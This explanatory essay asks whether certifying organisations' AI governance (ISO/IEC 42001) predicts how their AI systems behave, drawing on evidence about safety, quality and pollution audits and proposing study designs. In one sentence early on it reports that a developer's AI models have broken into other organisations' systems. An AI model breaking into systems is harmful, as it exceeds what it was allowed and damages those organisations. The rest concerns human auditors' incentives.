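No published study appears to compare the behaviour of AI systems from certified and uncertified organisations. The closest work on AI, the two pilots by Kim and colleagues, didn't measure how the systems performed. The bias audits required by New York's Local Law 144 contain results, but too few employers have published them to support a comparison.

The case for certification therefore rests on argument. DNV sells certification, and its *Navigating AI Governance and Assurance* argues that a structured approach forces organisations to "think before you act". This is plausible, since a lender that must review each update before release will probably catch some mistakes that a lender without a procedure would miss, but the argument doesn't show how many.

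Individual cases are weak evidence of whether certification predicts how systems behave. Bright Defense's *ISO 42001 Drives Shift to Formal AI Governance* lists Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business among the companies that have announced certificates. Anthropic's models have broken into other organisations' systems, but that doesn't show that certification failed, because nobody knows how many such incidents there would have been without it. Finding out would require a comparison group, which researchers have had in older fields.

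### Certified firms in older fields

The most relevant study concerns OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it prescribes processes. *The Future in Focus*, by the certifier LRQA, explains that a certified company doesn't have to achieve any particular level of safety.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with US government data on injuries at individual workplaces. They found that safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification. They then matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in each. They estimate that certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20 percent, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24 percent.

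Hypothetical figures show how the method separates the two effects:

| Injuries per 100 workers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Certified workplaces | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| Similar uncertified workplaces | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| All uncertified workplaces | 7.0 | 6.3 |

After certification, certified workplaces have 20 percent fewer injuries than similar workplaces, whose injury rate fell from 5.0 to 4.5 as injuries declined everywhere. They have 43 percent fewer injuries than uncertified workplaces in general, but the rest of that gap is due to selection, because safer workplaces were the ones that sought certificates.

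Matching can't remove every difference. A company might hire a determined safety manager who applies for the certificate and replaces the dangerous machines. The researchers would credit certification with the whole improvement, although the manager might have replaced the machines anyway.

Certifiers have an interest in the result. Bureau Veritas says an association of certifiers supplied the certification data, though the injury figures came from the government. BSI describes a sample of roughly 300 certified workplaces and claims that the research "conclusively" proved the benefit of such a standard. That claim is too strong, because the study couldn't assign certificates at random. In a small sample of six companies in Iran, injuries were not clearly lower in the years when the companies held the certificate.

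Evidence on ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, is less useful here. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) compared adopters with matched companies in a sample of nearly 1,000 Californian firms. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business. The working-paper version also reports that sales, employment and payroll grew faster at the adopters that survived. These results show that certified firms did well, but not that their products were better. Some customers buy only from certified suppliers, so a certificate could increase a company's sales without improving its products.

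#### When selection is useful

Selection is a problem for a government deciding whether to make certification compulsory, because it would want to know how much certification improves companies. Companies forced to apply might do only the minimum.

The lender's investors instead want to know which lenders have sound models. A certificate could help them even if getting it improved nothing, provided that better lenders were more likely to have one. It would help less if every large customer began to demand certificates, because careless lenders would then get them too.

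Even a real difference between certified and uncertified lenders might not tell investors much about one model. Suppose 25 percent of uncertified lenders have a seriously biased model, and the figure for certified lenders is a fifth lower, at 20 percent. Now suppose a direct test catches 90 percent of biased models and wrongly fails 5 percent of sound ones. The chance that a lender has a biased model would be:

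| What the investors know | Chance of a biased model |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 percent |
| The lender has a certificate | 20 percent |
| The model passed the test | 3.4 percent |
| Both | 2.6 percent |

On the day it is run, a test of a lender's AI system is far more informative than a certificate of the lender's procedures. Six months later, the lender has released another version and the test result no longer applies, but the procedures the certifier examined may still be in use. A certificate is therefore most valuable as evidence about versions that nobody outside the lender has tested, and researchers should look for its effect in those versions.

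### How auditors' findings vary

Certificates can predict behaviour only if auditors find and report what is wrong. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. One large auditing firm carried out all the audits. The researchers compared audits of the same supplier over time, so lasting differences between suppliers don't explain the results.

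The average audit found 6.5 violations. Other things being equal, auditors reported:

- 8 percent fewer when the supplier or its agent paid for the audit instead of the buyer;
- 4 percent fewer when the team included someone who had audited that supplier before;
- about one more for every seven extra training courses that the team's most highly trained member had taken;
- 6 percent more when the team was all women, and 7 percent more when it was mixed, than when it was all men.

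A graduate degree made no significant difference, which suggests that training in how to audit matters more than general education. Longer experience helped at first, but the benefit shrank as experience grew.

Short and colleagues counted reported violations but couldn't check them against the true number. An auditor who reported more might have been more observant or just fussier. But it seems unlikely that a factory would have fewer real violations because it paid the auditor itself. The results give the lender a reason to change auditors between yearly visits, although a new auditor would need time to learn how the lender's system works.

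A certificate can also be badly wrong. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits. Auditors had certified the factory against a respected standard for working conditions weeks earlier.

#### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories must pay private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on 473 plants over two years. About half the plants kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

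1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of taking measurements.
3. They sent a second team, unannounced, to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were close to the second team's.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported in 29 percent of audits that a reading was within the legal limit, often just below it. The new system made them 80 percent less likely to do this. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest firms.

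Average pollution at the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest ones. Duflo and colleagues suggest that these plants cut pollution because they expected the regulator to receive accurate reports, and the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters. Honest audits might have reduced pollution much less if nobody had acted on them.

Gujarat's old audit system had sensible rules. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a licence renewed every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000. Some auditors probably never took the measurements. ISO/IEC 42006 also has rules on competence and independence, but Gujarat's experience suggests that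 such rules won't be enough if clients can shop around for a cheap and lenient auditor.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each one mattered. The supply-chain results suggest that changing who pays might have a fairly small effect by itself. Repeat measurements and a realistic fee may account for much of the trial's overall effect.

The trial also shows that auditors can be dishonest even when direct tests are required. Gujarat's auditors were supposed to measure pollution itself against numerical limits, but they still misreported it.

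According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, in March 2026 of fabricating evidence for security certifications and sending customers to audit firms that approved the reports without properly checking them. The accusations remain unproven. One of the standards involved was ISO 27001, which covers information security. Until 2027, auditors can count ISO 27001 audits towards qualifying to lead an AI audit.

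### How far the results carry over to AI

The findings on auditors' incentives probably carry over best to AI. AI certifiers depend on their clients for fees and repeat business much as factory auditors do, and this dependence, like friendships between auditors and clients, has little to do with the technology.

The 20 percent reduction in injuries is a much weaker guide. A factory may use the same machines for ten years, so an improvement made for the first audit can last. But the lender releases six versions of its model during one three-year certificate, and the certifier might visit only once for every two versions. With so many changes to manage, procedures matter more but also have more chances to fail.

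Harm from AI is also harder to count than injuries from machinery. When a machine injures someone, the company usually knows and can change its procedures. A lender doesn't find out which of the applicants it refused would have repaid, so its procedures could be wrong for years unnoticed. Researchers would have the same difficulty. A certified lender might even record more incidents than an uncertified one because it looks for them, so a study that relied on companies' own reports could make certification appear harmful.

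AI is easier to study than emissions in one respect. Emissions change daily, so Gujarat's second team could never repeat a measurement exactly. If the lender keeps the old version of its credit model and the test data, a second team can rerun the first team's test and should get the same scores. A certifier could do this for a random fifth of its clients' test reports at modest cost, and ISO/IEC 42006 would be a natural place to require it.

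### Studies that could settle the matter

Researchers could pair each lender that is about to apply for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate with a similar lender that isn't, matching them on size, country, loan type, model vendor and the results of a first round of tests. Testers who didn't know which lenders had certificates would then test every model against criteria fixed in advance, and repeat the tests after each update for two years. If certification works, the certified lenders should have fewer bad updates.

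The sample would have to be large. If 30 percent of uncertified lenders' models fail, the researchers would need about 120 lenders in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop to 15 percent among certified lenders. They would need about 850 in each group to detect a drop to 24 percent, the same proportional improvement as in the injury study. Recording how far each model is from the limit, instead of just whether it passes, would reduce these numbers, as would running several tests on each model.

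Lenders with bad models might refuse to take part, especially if they had no certificate to protect. A regulator could solve this by requiring access. The study would be harder to run on frontier developers, because there are few of them and several of the largest already have certificates.

A lottery would control for selection bias better than matching. A government could offer to pay for certification, let 240 lenders apply, and randomly choose half to start now and half to start in two years. Both groups would want a certificate, so motivation would be unlikely to explain any later difference between their models. Some lenders on the waiting list might improve their procedures early, which would make the effect of certification look smaller than it is.

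#### Two teams, one system

Another study would check whether auditors agree. Two teams would examine the same system separately, using the same criteria, without seeing each other's work. Suppose they did this for 50 systems:

| | Second team passes it | Second team fails it |
|---|---|---|
| First team passes it | 40 | 3 |
| First team fails it | 3 | 4 |

The teams agree on 44 of the 50 systems, or 88 percent, which sounds good. But each team passes 86 percent of systems, so they would agree about 76 percent of the time even if they chose at random. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

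*Kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)*

Agreement between the two teams, corrected for chance, is (0.88 − 0.76) ÷ (1 − 0.76), or 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The second team passed three of the seven systems that the first team failed, so a lender that failed its first audit would have good reason to try another auditor.

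Two teams can agree and both be wrong, so the researchers should also plant known faults in some of the systems, such as a version that misreads joint bank accounts. They could then count how many of these faults each team found, which Short and colleagues could not do. They could also assign half the systems to auditors the company chose and paid, and the other half to auditors paid from a central pool, to see whether the results from Gujarat hold for AI.

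The same design would work for certificates if two certifiers assessed the same lender. Doing this before the larger comparison would be sensible, because if certifiers often disagree, whether a lender counts as "certified" depends partly on which certifier it hired.
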